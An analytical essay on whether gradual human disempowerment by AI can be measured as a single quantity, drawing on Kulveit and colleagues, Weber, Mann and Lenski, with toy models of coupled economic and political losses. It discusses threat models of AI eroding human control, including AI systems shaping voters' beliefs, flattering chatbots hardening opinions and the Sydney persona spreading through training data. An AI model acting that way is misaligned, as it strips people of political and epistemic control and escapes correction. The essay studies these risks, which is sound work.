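# Whether human disempowerment by AI can be measured as one quantity

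## What it would mean for disempowerment to be one quantity

Human disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish it from extinction and poverty, because people might survive and live comfortably while AI systems, or the few people who own them, come to decide how the economy runs, what governments do and what the public believes. Some researchers treat disempowerment as a single quantity that a society can have more or less of. Others see it as several losses, one of which can grow while another shrinks, and think there is no defensible way to combine them into a total.

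In an imagined country, AI systems do most of the work. The government taxes the profits and pays every citizen an income, which grows each year until most households live better than they ever did on wages. Elections still take place, but the state no longer needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Ministers have little reason to heed them, and votes have less and less effect. After twenty years, people have more money but less political influence, so it is difficult to say whether they are more or less disempowered than before.

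In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit, a co-founder of the ACS Research Group, compares future countries run mostly by AI with today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows that humanity could stay numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing its influence over civilisation's direction.

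The people in the imagined country have gained power if we judge by what households can buy, but lost it if we judge by what their votes do. Their economic power has also changed in conflicting ways. A household with twice the money can do things it could not do before, but someone who lives on a state payment has nothing to withhold, whereas a worker can strike, and the government can cut the payment at will. A sceptic could reasonably argue that such income gives people little control over resources, but that does not cancel the gain in what they can buy.

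### The definition and the systems it covers

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that incremental progress in AI can erode human influence over society without a sudden takeover or a coordinated attempt by machines to seize power. They describe the end result as humans being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) quote that phrase in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and add that the argument allows for varying levels of disempowerment, both relative and absolute. The distinction matters in the imagined country, where household incomes can rise every year while households' share of all income falls.

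The definition joins two abilities with an "or", so people who can neither command resources nor influence outcomes are completely disempowered. But it gives no rule for comparing people who command more resources and influence fewer outcomes with people in the opposite position. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same problem when they represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for its absence and 1 for strong influence. They call the interval "an orientation, not a calibrated scale", and they leave open how influence is distributed among people.

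Kulveit and colleagues apply their argument to the economy, culture and states. People influence these systems explicitly, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because a system that cannot run without people has to keep serving them to some extent. Both kinds of influence weaken when AI replaces human labour and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one system may reinforce losses in the others.

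It has since become convenient to divide social life into four domains in which people can hold or lose control: economic, political, epistemic (what people know and believe) and cultural. This list is not in the original argument, where Kulveit and colleagues include beliefs and public opinion under culture. Separating them is useful because people could keep their music, festivals and manners while losing the means to check whether what they read is true. But other divisions would be just as reasonable. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) counts five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and traces each among four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and advanced AI systems. It lists physical force separately, whereas the four-domain list would include it in politics. Any claim that people are losing control "in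 every domain" therefore depends on how many domains the writer chooses to count.

### Three claims inside "one-dimensional"

The claim that disempowerment is one-dimensional could mean any of three things. It could mean that there is one underlying property, so that a lost vote and a lost livelihood are losses of the same thing. It could mean that losses in different domains rise and fall together over time. Or it could mean that one scale ranks every state of the world from more to less disempowered. These claims are independent, as everyday examples can show, but writers easily shift from one to another.

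Children's height and weight increase together from year to year, closely enough that a doctor who knows one can make a fair guess at the other. They are still two properties, one measured in centimetres and the other in kilograms. Their correlation doesn't give us a single scale of size, because if one child is tall and thin and another is short and heavy, neither is simply bigger than the other.

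A consumer price index is the opposite case. Bread may become more expensive while televisions become cheaper, but the index still ranks every year because statisticians have decided how much each good should count. The decathlon similarly converts seconds and metres into points and ranks every athlete who finishes, although a fast hundred metres and a long javelin throw are not amounts of the same thing. A single scale therefore does not require its components to move together or share a common property.

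Things that share a property may not rise and fall together, and the property may not fit on a scale from least to most. A family's savings accounts all hold money, but moving money between them raises one balance and lowers another. Hue is a single property of paint, but hues form a circle, so none is the lowest or highest.

Evidence for one claim should therefore not count as evidence for the others. If wages, voter influence and public knowledge all fell over the same decade, that would support the claim that they move together. It would not show whether the three are the same underlying thing, or how to compare a country strong in one with a country strong in another.

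A profile is a list of separate scores, one for each domain or kind of power. A scalar is a single number that ranks every state from more to less disempowered. Suppose the people of the imagined country began with 5 out of 10 for economic control and 6 for political control, where a higher score means more control, and twenty years later they have 8 and 3. If both scores count equally, the total is 11 both times. The people have gained power overall if economic control counts for slightly more, and lost it if political control does.

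Dominance is a way to compare profiles without deciding how much each score counts. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If the government now cuts the payments and the scores drop from 8 and 3 to 4 and 3, the profile before the cut dominates the profile after it, because economic control was better and political control was the same. Neither the original profile (5 and 6) nor the later one (8 and 3) dominates the other. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked like this is a partial order.

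A partial order can leave most pairs of profiles unranked, because someone who refuses to weigh domains against each other can rank two profiles only when one dominates the other. If scores in different domains were independent and never tied, the chance of this would be one in two for two domains and would halve with each added domain. It would be one in eight for four domains and one in sixteen for the five kinds of power in *The Digital Gorilla*.

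Co-movement matters for the question of a scale, even though it does not imply one. If losses in all domains moved in perfect step, then for any two moments in a country's history, either one would have greater losses in every domain or the two would be level. Every index that goes up when any score goes up would put those moments in the same order, so it would not matter for the ordering how much politics counted against economics. This holds only while the domains move together. A policy of paying citizens out of AI profits may push economic and political control apart, and the ordering could then depend on how much each counts.

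### The positions that follow

Many who write about disempowerment hold that losses in different domains are linked in practice, but they differ on how tightly. Kulveit and colleagues write cautiously that distortions across domains "may be mutually reinforcing". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the firmer claim that people who lose economic leverage also lose political and social influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the boldest claim, in a scenario where human agency in the economy, politics and culture decays simultaneously. The scenario is set around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a chain in which a culture that has drifted away from human interests distorts politics, which then distorts the regulation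 of the economy.

These accounts agree on the direction but differ on timing. In a chain, some domains would be worse off than others until the decline reached them all, whereas simultaneous decay would leave no such interval. The accounts also disagree about where the trouble starts, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* begins with the economy and *Memetic Capture* with culture. They share a claim about causes, which doesn't imply a common property or a scale. For the imagined country, this claim implies that prosperity without political influence will not last, because people who cannot defend their payments will eventually lose them.

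Others hold that disempowerment, or the control that people lose through it, has to be described as a profile rather than a single quantity. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and write that it "is not a binary state". People can hold control at different levels, and losing it at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a family that lets a car drive itself still chooses where to go. Control also varies between groups, since one group may control a situation over which another has lost control. This is a problem for any list of scores by domain, because one score for "the people" can hide a gain for some of them and a loss for the rest.

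Sienicki and Sienicki also favour separate scores, but for the state of humanity as a whole. They describe it by biological survival, civilisational capacity and agency, which they say need not share a scale. For example, a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of a terrible catastrophe could still be able to recover. Yet they treat all of human agency as one entry, so a domain-by-domain profile of disempowerment would have to fit inside it. Anyone who prefers profiles therefore still has to decide how finely to divide disempowerment. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, goes below the level of domains and distinguishes power over other people from power to bring things about oneself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, distinguishes what it calls situational disempowerment from diminished agency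 and from deference.

The remaining position is that a single number can be constructed whether or not disempowerment is naturally one quantity. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical case for trying. It cites the Human Development Index, which the United Nations publishes to compare countries, as a figure that drew attention to more than income and that policymakers could follow over time. The paper's proposed index would track the power that groups such as technology companies hold over others in the world of AI, which is narrower than the power of humanity as a whole. The paper also repeats a warning from the scholar David Baldwin that using a single number is a common mistake in measuring power. It proposes starting from several dimensions of power and combining them afterwards, which only partly addresses the warning because the result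 is still a single number.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and derive a formula for the long-term power of a whole population, which they want AI systems to promote. They do not claim to capture everything that people mean by power. They start with the range of goals each person would be able to attain, then combine these across people and time, with extra concern for those who have least. The formula does not distinguish between domains, so voting out a government and buying a house both count simply as goals. For the imagined country, it would give a definite answer that depended, roughly, on whether the payments had brought more goals within people's reach than the weakened elections had taken away.

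## The argument that losses of control move together

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the longer version of a position paper, gives two reasons why losses of control might move together. The first is that economies, states and cultures all depend on people, so a substitute for people weakens human influence in all three. The second is that a loss in one can cause losses in the others.

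One argument is that losses of control share a cause, and a separate argument is that one loss leads to another. Two neighbouring farms, for example, may both lose their crops to a drought across the valley or to a fire that spreads from one field to the next. A firebreak could save the second farm from the fire, but a drought harms each farm according to its own soil and wells, whatever happens next door.

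### The common cause

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product in the United States, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to mean that people drive most of both demand and supply. For example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they are paid to, and the customer usually buys it with money from a job. If AI did those jobs, most of the money would no longer go to workers. Strikes would lose their power once employers could replace the strikers, and boycotts would matter less once households accounted for a smaller share of demand.

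Taxes give people similar leverage over the state. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that the need for tax revenue pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A government that could tax the output of AI systems would have less reason to educate people or keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues' main precedent is states that depend on oil revenue.

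A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits them from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints, and might let a state stop an uprising before it put any pressure on the government.

In a less familiar argument, about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as competing to spread, which until now they could do only through people. A recipe or a way of settling disputes tended to last because it helped the people who used it. An ideology that ruined its followers could do great harm, but it tended to disappear as their communities failed. AI systems can now produce and pass on cultural material themselves, so harmful culture might no longer be limited in this way.

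Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much of the work of spreading it, so the case shows only that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

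A common cause of this kind pushes the losses in the same direction, but they can still differ in size. How much influence people lose in a system depends on how much it relied on them and how soon AI can replace them. For example, an army could replace most of its pilots with drones while the law still required human judges in every court. People would then have lost much more influence in the army than in the courts, even though both are part of political control.

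Voting is the hardest case for this argument because the right to vote doesn't depend on anyone's labour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, proposes redistribution to address economic losses and politics to address other kinds of disempowerment, since people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to survive, but doubt that they will decide much once politicians rely on AI systems to advise them and draft their laws, and once the state can roll back civil liberties with little harm to itself.

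Pensioners offer some support for the more hopeful view. Most have stopped working and few could fight, yet parties court them because they vote in large numbers. But their states still depend on other people's work, and they share courts and ballots with those workers. Nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly any citizen had leverage from working or fighting, so it is hard to know how much influence pensioners would keep there.

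### How a loss in one system spreads

The second argument starts from how economies, states and cultures already influence one another. Companies buy media outlets and lobby ministers. Governments write property law and school curricula. Public opinion decides elections, and stigma can leave an industry short of talent. Kulveit and colleagues claim that these connections operate whether or not they serve human values. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking.

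The connections between domains can spread gains in human control as well as losses. Health campaigners also used public opinion and legislation, and smoking declined in many countries as a result. If gains can spread as easily as losses, the connections explain why control might change in the same direction across domains, but not why it should decline in all of them.

Tom Davidson makes this difficulty clear in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper. He accepts a strong link between economic and cultural power, and uses it to argue that people would probably keep both. He agrees that wages would disappear, but expects people to go on owning capital and living on the income. They would then have far more money than AI systems and would dominate the demand for culture, even if AI produced most of it. He also expects that people harmed by addictive products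 would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who flourished.

Kulveit and colleagues need a separate argument to show that the direction is downward, and they base it on incentives. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in its army or administration may fall behind a rival. An individual may prefer an AI companion because it is patient. Nobody has to plan the overall result. These pressures exist separately, so they would push people out of all three systems even if the systems had no effect on one another.

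Davidson doubts that the pressure is strong enough to disempower everyone. He argues that there are few leading countries and AI companies, and that if AI is well aligned, their heads would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming. In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require many parties to act together. He imagines small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make binding threats. He says he isn't certain, and that the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

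This disagreement is about how much control people will lose and which people will lose it. Davidson thinks extreme concentration of power among a few humans is roughly ten times as likely as everyone being disempowered even with alignment solved. In his scenario, most people would lose wages and political influence together, while a small elite would gain both. An average over the whole population could completely hide this difference between the two groups.

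His assumption that capital income will protect people also has a weakness, because ownership means little unless a state enforces it. If the state failed to protect their savings, people whose labour had no value would be hurt far more than people today, who can usually earn more. People who live on capital might keep their economic power for as long as they had political protection, and lose both together if that protection failed.

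### Shifting the burden

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that people may weaken one system by using it to repair another. Their main example is redistribution, which the imagined country can illustrate.

Suppose that an average household once paid 30 in tax and received 10 in cash benefits. If enough households had stopped working, the government would have run out of money. After automation, the household pays no tax and receives 40, which the government collects from the owners of AI systems. The household may be better off, but citizens have lost their economic leverage over the state, because refusing to work no longer reduces tax revenue. The state has also gained economic leverage over them, because it can ruin a household by stopping the payments.

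The same thing can happen when the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture. This requires the power to decide what people may see and say, which the state could later use to protect itself from criticism. Giving voters more direct control over the state would avoid this danger but expose the state to any influence AI had on public opinion.

Burden-shifting is usually part of the argument that losses of control move together, but its first effect is to move them apart. In the redistribution example, household income rises while political control falls, and the two could keep diverging for decades. Kulveit and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that separate systems may drift "at different rates", although they expect a loss in one to spread to the others eventually. In summarizing their argument, they also say only that disempowerment would be likely if the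 systems became increasingly misaligned with what people want, especially in a correlated way.

Two proposals for avoiding the trap depend on the delay. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, which makes sense only if political control outlasts economic control for a while. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that states give every citizen a key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease out. Unlike a cash payment, the key would give people something to withhold, much as workers can withhold their labour. It would work only while computing power was scarce and the state could not cancel the keys, so it would reduce people's dependence on politics but not end it.

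### When two losses become one number

A small model can show how links between domains might turn two losses into one. Its rates are illustrative, and no source estimates them. Let e be the share of economic control that people in a country have lost, and p the share of political control. While both are small, suppose that they grow each year at these rates:

e′ = 0.10e + 0.05p

p′ = 0.05e + 0.02p

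On its own, the economic loss grows by 10% a year, perhaps because each round of automation funds the next, while the political loss grows by only 2%. The two terms with 0.05 couple the losses, so each loss grows faster when the other is larger.

If the ratio of the two losses stayed fixed, one number would describe both. Writing r for p/e, the equations give

r′ = 0.05 − 0.08r − 0.05r²

This is zero when r is about 0.48. The ratio rises below that value and falls above it, so the political loss always tends towards a little under half the economic loss. Close to 0.48, any deviation shrinks by about 63% every 8 years or so. Once the ratio settles, both losses grow at about 12.4% a year, and anyone who knows one can calculate the other.

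The table follows two countries. At first, people in country A have lost 0.5% of their economic control and no political control, and the reverse is true in country B.

| Year | A: economic loss | A: political loss | A: ratio | B: economic loss | B: political loss | B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | none |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.33 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.47 |
| 20 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.44 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.69 |
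| 30 | 16.9% | 7.9% | 0.47 | 7.9% | 4.2% | 0.54 |

In year 10, country A has lost more economic control and country B has lost more political control, so which has lost more overall depends on how much each domain counts. From about year 14, A has lost more in both domains, so it has lost more overall however the two are weighted.

Without the coupling terms, the ratio falls towards zero at 8% a year. If one country starts with ten times the ratio of another, it will always have ten times the ratio. A one-way chain can make the ratio settle above zero, but only if the faster loss drives the slower one. When only economic losses damage politics, the ratio settles at about 0.63. When only political losses damage the economy, it falls towards zero, because the economic loss keeps growing faster than the political loss. Anyone who describes disempowerment as a chain therefore needs to say which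 domain declines fastest, as well as which declines first.

The model applies only while losses are small. Nobody can lose more than all of their control, so growth must slow as losses become large, but the equations don't include this slowing. If country A began with an economic loss of 5%, that loss would reach about 49% by year 20. The equations no longer apply at that point, and the ratio has still not quite settled. If both losses eventually became total, the ratio would change again, to 1.

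The equations also omit burden-shifting, which would abruptly change the ratio of political to economic loss. Suppose that in year 20 country A introduces payments that cut its economic loss from 4.9% to 2.5% but raise its political loss from 2.2% to 4%. The ratio jumps from 0.44 to 1.6. It is still about 0.8 after eight years and about 0.6 after sixteen. A government that redesigned its payments every few years could keep the ratio from settling.

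### Models with one variable, and the missing resistance

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* models the feedback by assuming a single quantity from the start. That quantity, C, is the capacity of human institutions to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. Each year C shrinks by up to 8%, depending on how many decisions institutions delegate to AI, and by a further 9% if the capacity goes unused. As C falls, institutions delegate more. At these rates, C passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates put that point at 40 to 50 years, and faster rates put it at 8 to 12. C passes the point in all three cases, which the paper treats as a sign that its conclusion is robust.

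The equation for C allows it to fall or stay level but never to grow, so much of that ending follows from the form of the equation. The paper also claims that economic, political and cultural agency decay together, but it doesn't give them separate variables that could diverge. Its historical test is also weak. It reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that prevention's share of all federal spending fell from about 86% to about 52%. Federal spending in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion would have been less than 6% of it, not 86%.

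One of the paper's remedies is to put firewalls between domains, such as limits on corporate political speech, to stop money from buying political influence. In the two-domain model, a perfect firewall would remove the coupling terms. The economic loss would then grow at 10% a year and the political loss at 2%, instead of both approaching 12.4%. Because the two losses would no longer settle into a fixed ratio, a single number would describe the country less well if the policy succeeded.

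Both models also leave out public resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers whose union demanded protection from AI in 2023. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which models how much automation a society can absorb, notes that rising inequality can cause political instability, which constrains further automation.

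Resistance can keep the ratio in the two-domain model from settling if it is strong enough. Suppose that political losses provoke a backlash that slows the economic ones, so that the first equation becomes e′ = 0.10e − 0.05p. The ratio then has no value at which to settle, and keeps rising for as long as the equations apply. With a weaker backlash, where the coefficient is below 0.032, country A's ratio could still settle.

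Kulveit and colleagues' reply is that AI-equipped security forces could predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks they assume this too readily, but he accepts that failed revolts may strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before an upheaval interrupted it. Much would depend on whether resistance came while states still needed human soldiers and workers. The Luddites resisted at such a time and still failed when the British government sent troops against them.

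Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and are already regulating AI differently. Losses of control could still be strongly linked within each country. For example, Europeans might keep most of their economic and political control while people elsewhere lost both. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such differences may not last, since countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence could face more powerful rivals whose people had less influence.

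If the domains are strongly coupled and resistance is weak, disempowerment could become nearly one-dimensional late in the process, after the domains have affected one another for a decade or two. But the argument is no reason to expect this in the early years, when citizens could most easily change course. At that stage, losses may start in different places, and governments are still trying to use one domain to offset losses in another.

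## The argument that control can be lost in one domain and kept in another

Long before anyone worried about AI, sociologists disagreed about whether power is one thing or several. Those who think it is several point out that money, honour, office and weapons come from different sources, and that people often have one without the others. If they are right, humans could lose control in one domain and keep it in another for much longer than a decade or two.

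### Class, status and party

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as people's chance of getting their way in a shared undertaking even when others resist. In an essay published in 1922, two years after his death, he described how classes, status groups and parties share power within a community. Members of a class have similar chances in the market because of what they own or can sell. Members of a status group have similar social honour and usually live in a similar style. A party is any organised group that tries to influence what the community does, whether it is a faction at court or a party that runs in elections.

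A landowning family, for example, may lose its estate and still dine with neighbours who would never invite the factory owner who bought it. The factory owner has wealth but not the family's social standing. If a well-organised union controls the town council, both the family and the factory owner may have little say in its decisions.

Weber thought these kinds of power were connected. He observed that property does not always bring honour, but that in the long run it does so with extraordinary regularity. The lecture notes *Sociology 250* describe him as a pluralist who held that power in one sphere may lead to power in another. The factory owner's grandchildren will probably be accepted in high society, but that takes two generations.

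### Four sources with different reach

In *The Sources of Social Power*, Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from organising meaning, norms and ritual, as churches do. Economic power comes from organising production and exchange, military power from organising violence, and political power from regulating a territory.

Mann separates economic from military power partly because they extend over different distances. According to Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, economic networks were extremely local for the first 2,500 years of Western civilisation. Armies reached further, although they could carry only enough food to march 50 to 60 miles and then had to live off the countryside. In recent centuries, economic networks have become more extensive than military ones.

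The four sources of power also work in different ways. *Sources of power*, a lecture outline of Mann's theory, contrasts authoritative power, which works by command, with diffused power, which spreads without anyone giving orders. Armies rely on command, markets are mostly diffused, and ideology is diffused but has some institutions, such as churches, that use command. A general can therefore order soldiers to take a hill but has no comparable way to order a population to believe in the war.

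Most theorists treat military power as part of state power, but Mann separates the two for historical reasons. The earliest states had little or no military capacity, and most later ones did not control every armed force in their territory. Some armies conquered land without direction from the state they were based in. Even an official army is usually separate enough from the rest of the government to overthrow it. This is awkward for a list of domains that puts military power under politics, because a coup would appear only as a change within a single score.

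None of the four sources is ultimately primary in Mann's account, because each has always depended on the others. An army needs farmers to feed it, for instance, and farmers need someone to settle disputes over land. One or two sources usually predominate at a given time, but these have changed over time. Domhoff thinks economic power predominates in the United States today.

Mann (2016), in *Response to the critics*, calls the relations between the four sources of social power "orthogonal", meaning that each has its own logic of development and none reduces to another. He does not seem to mean that they are uncorrelated, as the word would imply in statistics, because he also writes that they are often entwined. He could accept that all four had moved together for a century and still deny that they were one thing. His theory therefore counts against disempowerment being a single underlying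 property, but it leaves open how closely losses of control in different domains rise and fall together.

Mann's account also raises a problem for profiles. He insists that his sources of power are networks with their own boundaries, not dimensions of one bounded society. A Kenyan coffee farmer may sell at a price that depends on an exchange in New York, pay taxes to the government in Nairobi and belong to a church led from Rome. A list of scores for Kenya treats the country as a single unit, although her economic and religious networks extend beyond it.

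Medieval Europe is the best evidence in this tradition that sources of power can stay separate for a long time. By about 1150 to 1250, merchants and artisans had institutions whose autonomy Mann considers unmatched in other civilisations. Lords protected their property with their own knights, and the Church supplied common norms across borders. As late as 1505, state functions almost certainly used less than 1% of national wealth. Domhoff describes Europe's economic networks as fairly independent for about a thousand years, whereas China's were always under state control.

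The separation began to break down in Europe as markets grew and merchants wanted states to regulate and protect their trade. Then disciplined infantry defeated mounted nobles in a series of battles between 1302 and 1315. Nobles now needed standing armies, so they turned to the state to raise them, and merchants lent the state the money. Economic and political power grew together from then on. A new way of fighting thus helped end a separation that had lasted for centuries, which gives some reason to doubt that today's separations will survive AI.

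We also can't learn much about ordinary people from the medieval case. Merchants were independent of kings, but most peasants had little control over their land, their rulers or their Church. Separate sources of power can check one another while most people have hardly any of them, so their separation doesn't guarantee that people who lose control in one domain will keep it in another.

### Measuring how far ranks agree

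Lenski (1954), in *Status Crystallization*, gave researchers a way to measure this kind of disagreement between ranks. He ranked each person in a cross-section of metropolitan Detroit by income, occupation, education and ethnic group. Dollars and years of schooling have no common unit, so he used the distribution of respondents in each hierarchy to put all four on a common scale of 0 to 100.

He then calculated how closely each person's four scores agreed. He took the difference between each score and the person's average, squared the differences, added them, took the square root and subtracted the result from 100. Suppose one person scores 60 in every hierarchy and another scores 90, 30, 70 and 50. Both average 60. The first person's "crystallization" is 100, because the four scores are identical, and the second person's is about 55.

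Lenski found that people with low crystallization tended to be more politically liberal. This seemed to hold regardless of which ranks were high and which were low, though some combinations were more closely linked to liberalism than others. He called these conclusions tentative. He was firmer about the indices then in fashion, which averaged several ranks into one figure for socio-economic status, and judged them "seriously deficient" for a significant minority of the population.

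It is difficult to show that disagreement between ranks has an effect of its own. Suppose that a researcher predicts people's politics from their income rank x, their education rank y and the gap between the two:

ax + by + c(x − y) = (a + c)x + (b − c)y

The right-hand side has no gap term. Any effect of the gap could equally be the separate effects of income and education, and more data would not distinguish the two explanations. Lenski's formula avoids this exact equivalence by squaring the differences, but the result then depends on assumptions about how income and education each affect politics on their own.

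The same measure can describe the imagined country, whose economic score rose from 5 to 8 while its political score fell from 6 to 3, leaving the total at 11. On a ten-point version of Lenski's scale, crystallization falls from 9.3 to 6.5, which shows a change that the total misses. But the two numbers together don't show which domain's score fell, because scores of 3 and 8 would give the same total and crystallization as 8 and 3.

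Lenski's ranks are also limited as a model for disempowerment because they only compare people with one another. If everyone in Detroit had lost half their influence over their lives, the ranks would not have changed.

### Five kinds of power and the place of AI

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply a pluralist scheme directly to AI, drawing on Mann among others. In their account, economic power is the ability to allocate or withhold resources. Authoritative power rests on people's acceptance that someone may legitimately command them, and physical power rests on force and control of movement. They divide informational power into epistemic power, which determines what counts as fact, and narrative power, which shapes how people interpret facts.

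The division between epistemic and narrative power is less clear than it looks. A summary table defines epistemic power as control of raw data and information systems, and moves the shaping of knowledge to narrative power. A chatbot that misstates the unemployment rate exercises epistemic power by the earlier definition but might exercise narrative power by the table's.

They judge that AI's power is now most obvious in its epistemic and narrative forms. They support this directly only with a brief remark that systems which process so much information can begin to govern what people take to be true, citing a book from 2019, several years before chatbots came into wide use. Elsewhere they describe search engines, content moderation and credit scoring, which are enough reason to think that AI has epistemic power. But the claim that it has more of this kind of power than of the others requires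 a measure that can compare different kinds, and they don't offer one.

Another table has entries for people, states, enterprises and AI under each of the five kinds of power. For AI, it lists autonomous procurement under economic power, synthetic data under epistemic, AI companions under narrative, delegated decisions under authoritative and robotics under physical. It also includes a prediction that in a crisis, states will regain dominance over physical force, while AI and whoever holds the most data will gain authority over what counts as true. That would be a striking divergence between domains, but the table gives no measurements or historical cases to support it.

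The cases that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe in detail mostly concern delegated authority. A British system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and officials relied on its output so heavily that claimants had no meaningful way to object. In 2020, the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to grade students instead. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry forced the government to return to teachers' assessments. The public had lost control over grading but still had enough political influence to regain it.

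They are ambivalent about whether humans can lose one kind of power and keep the others. They call epistemic power "upstream" because data and knowledge also bring economic advantage, influence over policy and better military targeting, and they allow that AI might come to dominate all five kinds. Their scheme is useful for noticing where AI is gaining influence, but it gives little reason to expect the losses to stay separate.

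### Three possible futures

A better test is to describe particular futures and ask, for each one, what would stop a loss of control in one domain from spreading to the others. The scores below are invented, and 10 means full control.

| Future | Economic | Political | Epistemic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous people without political influence | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Voters whose beliefs AI forms | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
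| Poor community that governs itself | 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Every row adds up to 20, and none dominates another. A single index with equal weights would give the three populations the same disempowerment score.

People could be prosperous but have no political influence, much as in the imagined country after twenty years. Their prosperity could last partly because it would be cheap to maintain. Suppose households now receive 60 out of a national output of 100, and AI raises output to 1,000. The government could then double every household's income for 120, or 12% of output.

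A state might also still want legitimacy from its citizens. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, adds legitimacy to the revenue, labour and military service that states have needed from citizens. AI cannot replace the public's acceptance of its rulers as directly as it can replace workers and soldiers, though surveillance may make that acceptance less necessary. The state could keep spending money on its citizens for decades, as some oil monarchies have, but a new ruler who preferred to spend it on an arms race could end that support within a year.

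If voters got nearly all their information and advice from a few AI systems, AI could form their beliefs while elections stayed honest, courts stayed independent and governments did what the majority asked. Nobody would have to rig the vote, so the institutions that protect it could survive intact.

Lazar (2024) points out in *Automatic Authorities* that a slight effect on every voter can amount to a great deal of power over an evenly divided electorate. If 30 million voters are evenly split and AI persuades 0.5% of one side to switch, the other side wins by 150,000 votes, and the 75,000 people who switched may not notice that they were influenced.

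Some would object that these voters have lost political control too, because choosing a government means little if somebody else has shaped the choice. Chin and colleagues' definition of control supports this objection, since it includes the ability to set goals as well as achieve them. The political score would then drop from 8 to perhaps 3, and most of the divergence would disappear. Whether this future counts as a mixed case therefore depends on whether "political control" requires only that votes decide who governs, or also that voters form their own preferences.

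If the divergence is real, it could last longer than the one in the prosperous country. The students in 2020 could compare their grades with what their teachers had expected, but people rarely have a similar baseline for their own beliefs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe two effects that might make the problem more or less visible. Similar models could narrow the range of opinions that people express, while personalised chatbots that flatter their users could harden the opinions they already have. In the second case, elections might stay fiercely contested, and the public could easily take that as proof that people were thinking for themselves.

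If these voters learn of the problem in time, they also have a strong remedy, which is to elect a government that breaks up the suppliers or lets the public help set the rules for AI systems. In experiments that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, representative samples of the public drafted such rules. The resulting models performed about as well on safety as the developers' own versions and showed less bias.

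**The poor community** makes its own laws, speaks its own language and owns very little that AI companies want. Its poverty gives it some protection, because outsiders would gain little by taking over. There may be a distant precedent. Domhoff reports that before the first civilisations, ordinary people may have kept would-be rulers in check by mocking, shunning or killing them, or by moving to another group. Fixed hierarchies took hold where people farmed fertile river valleys that they could not easily leave.

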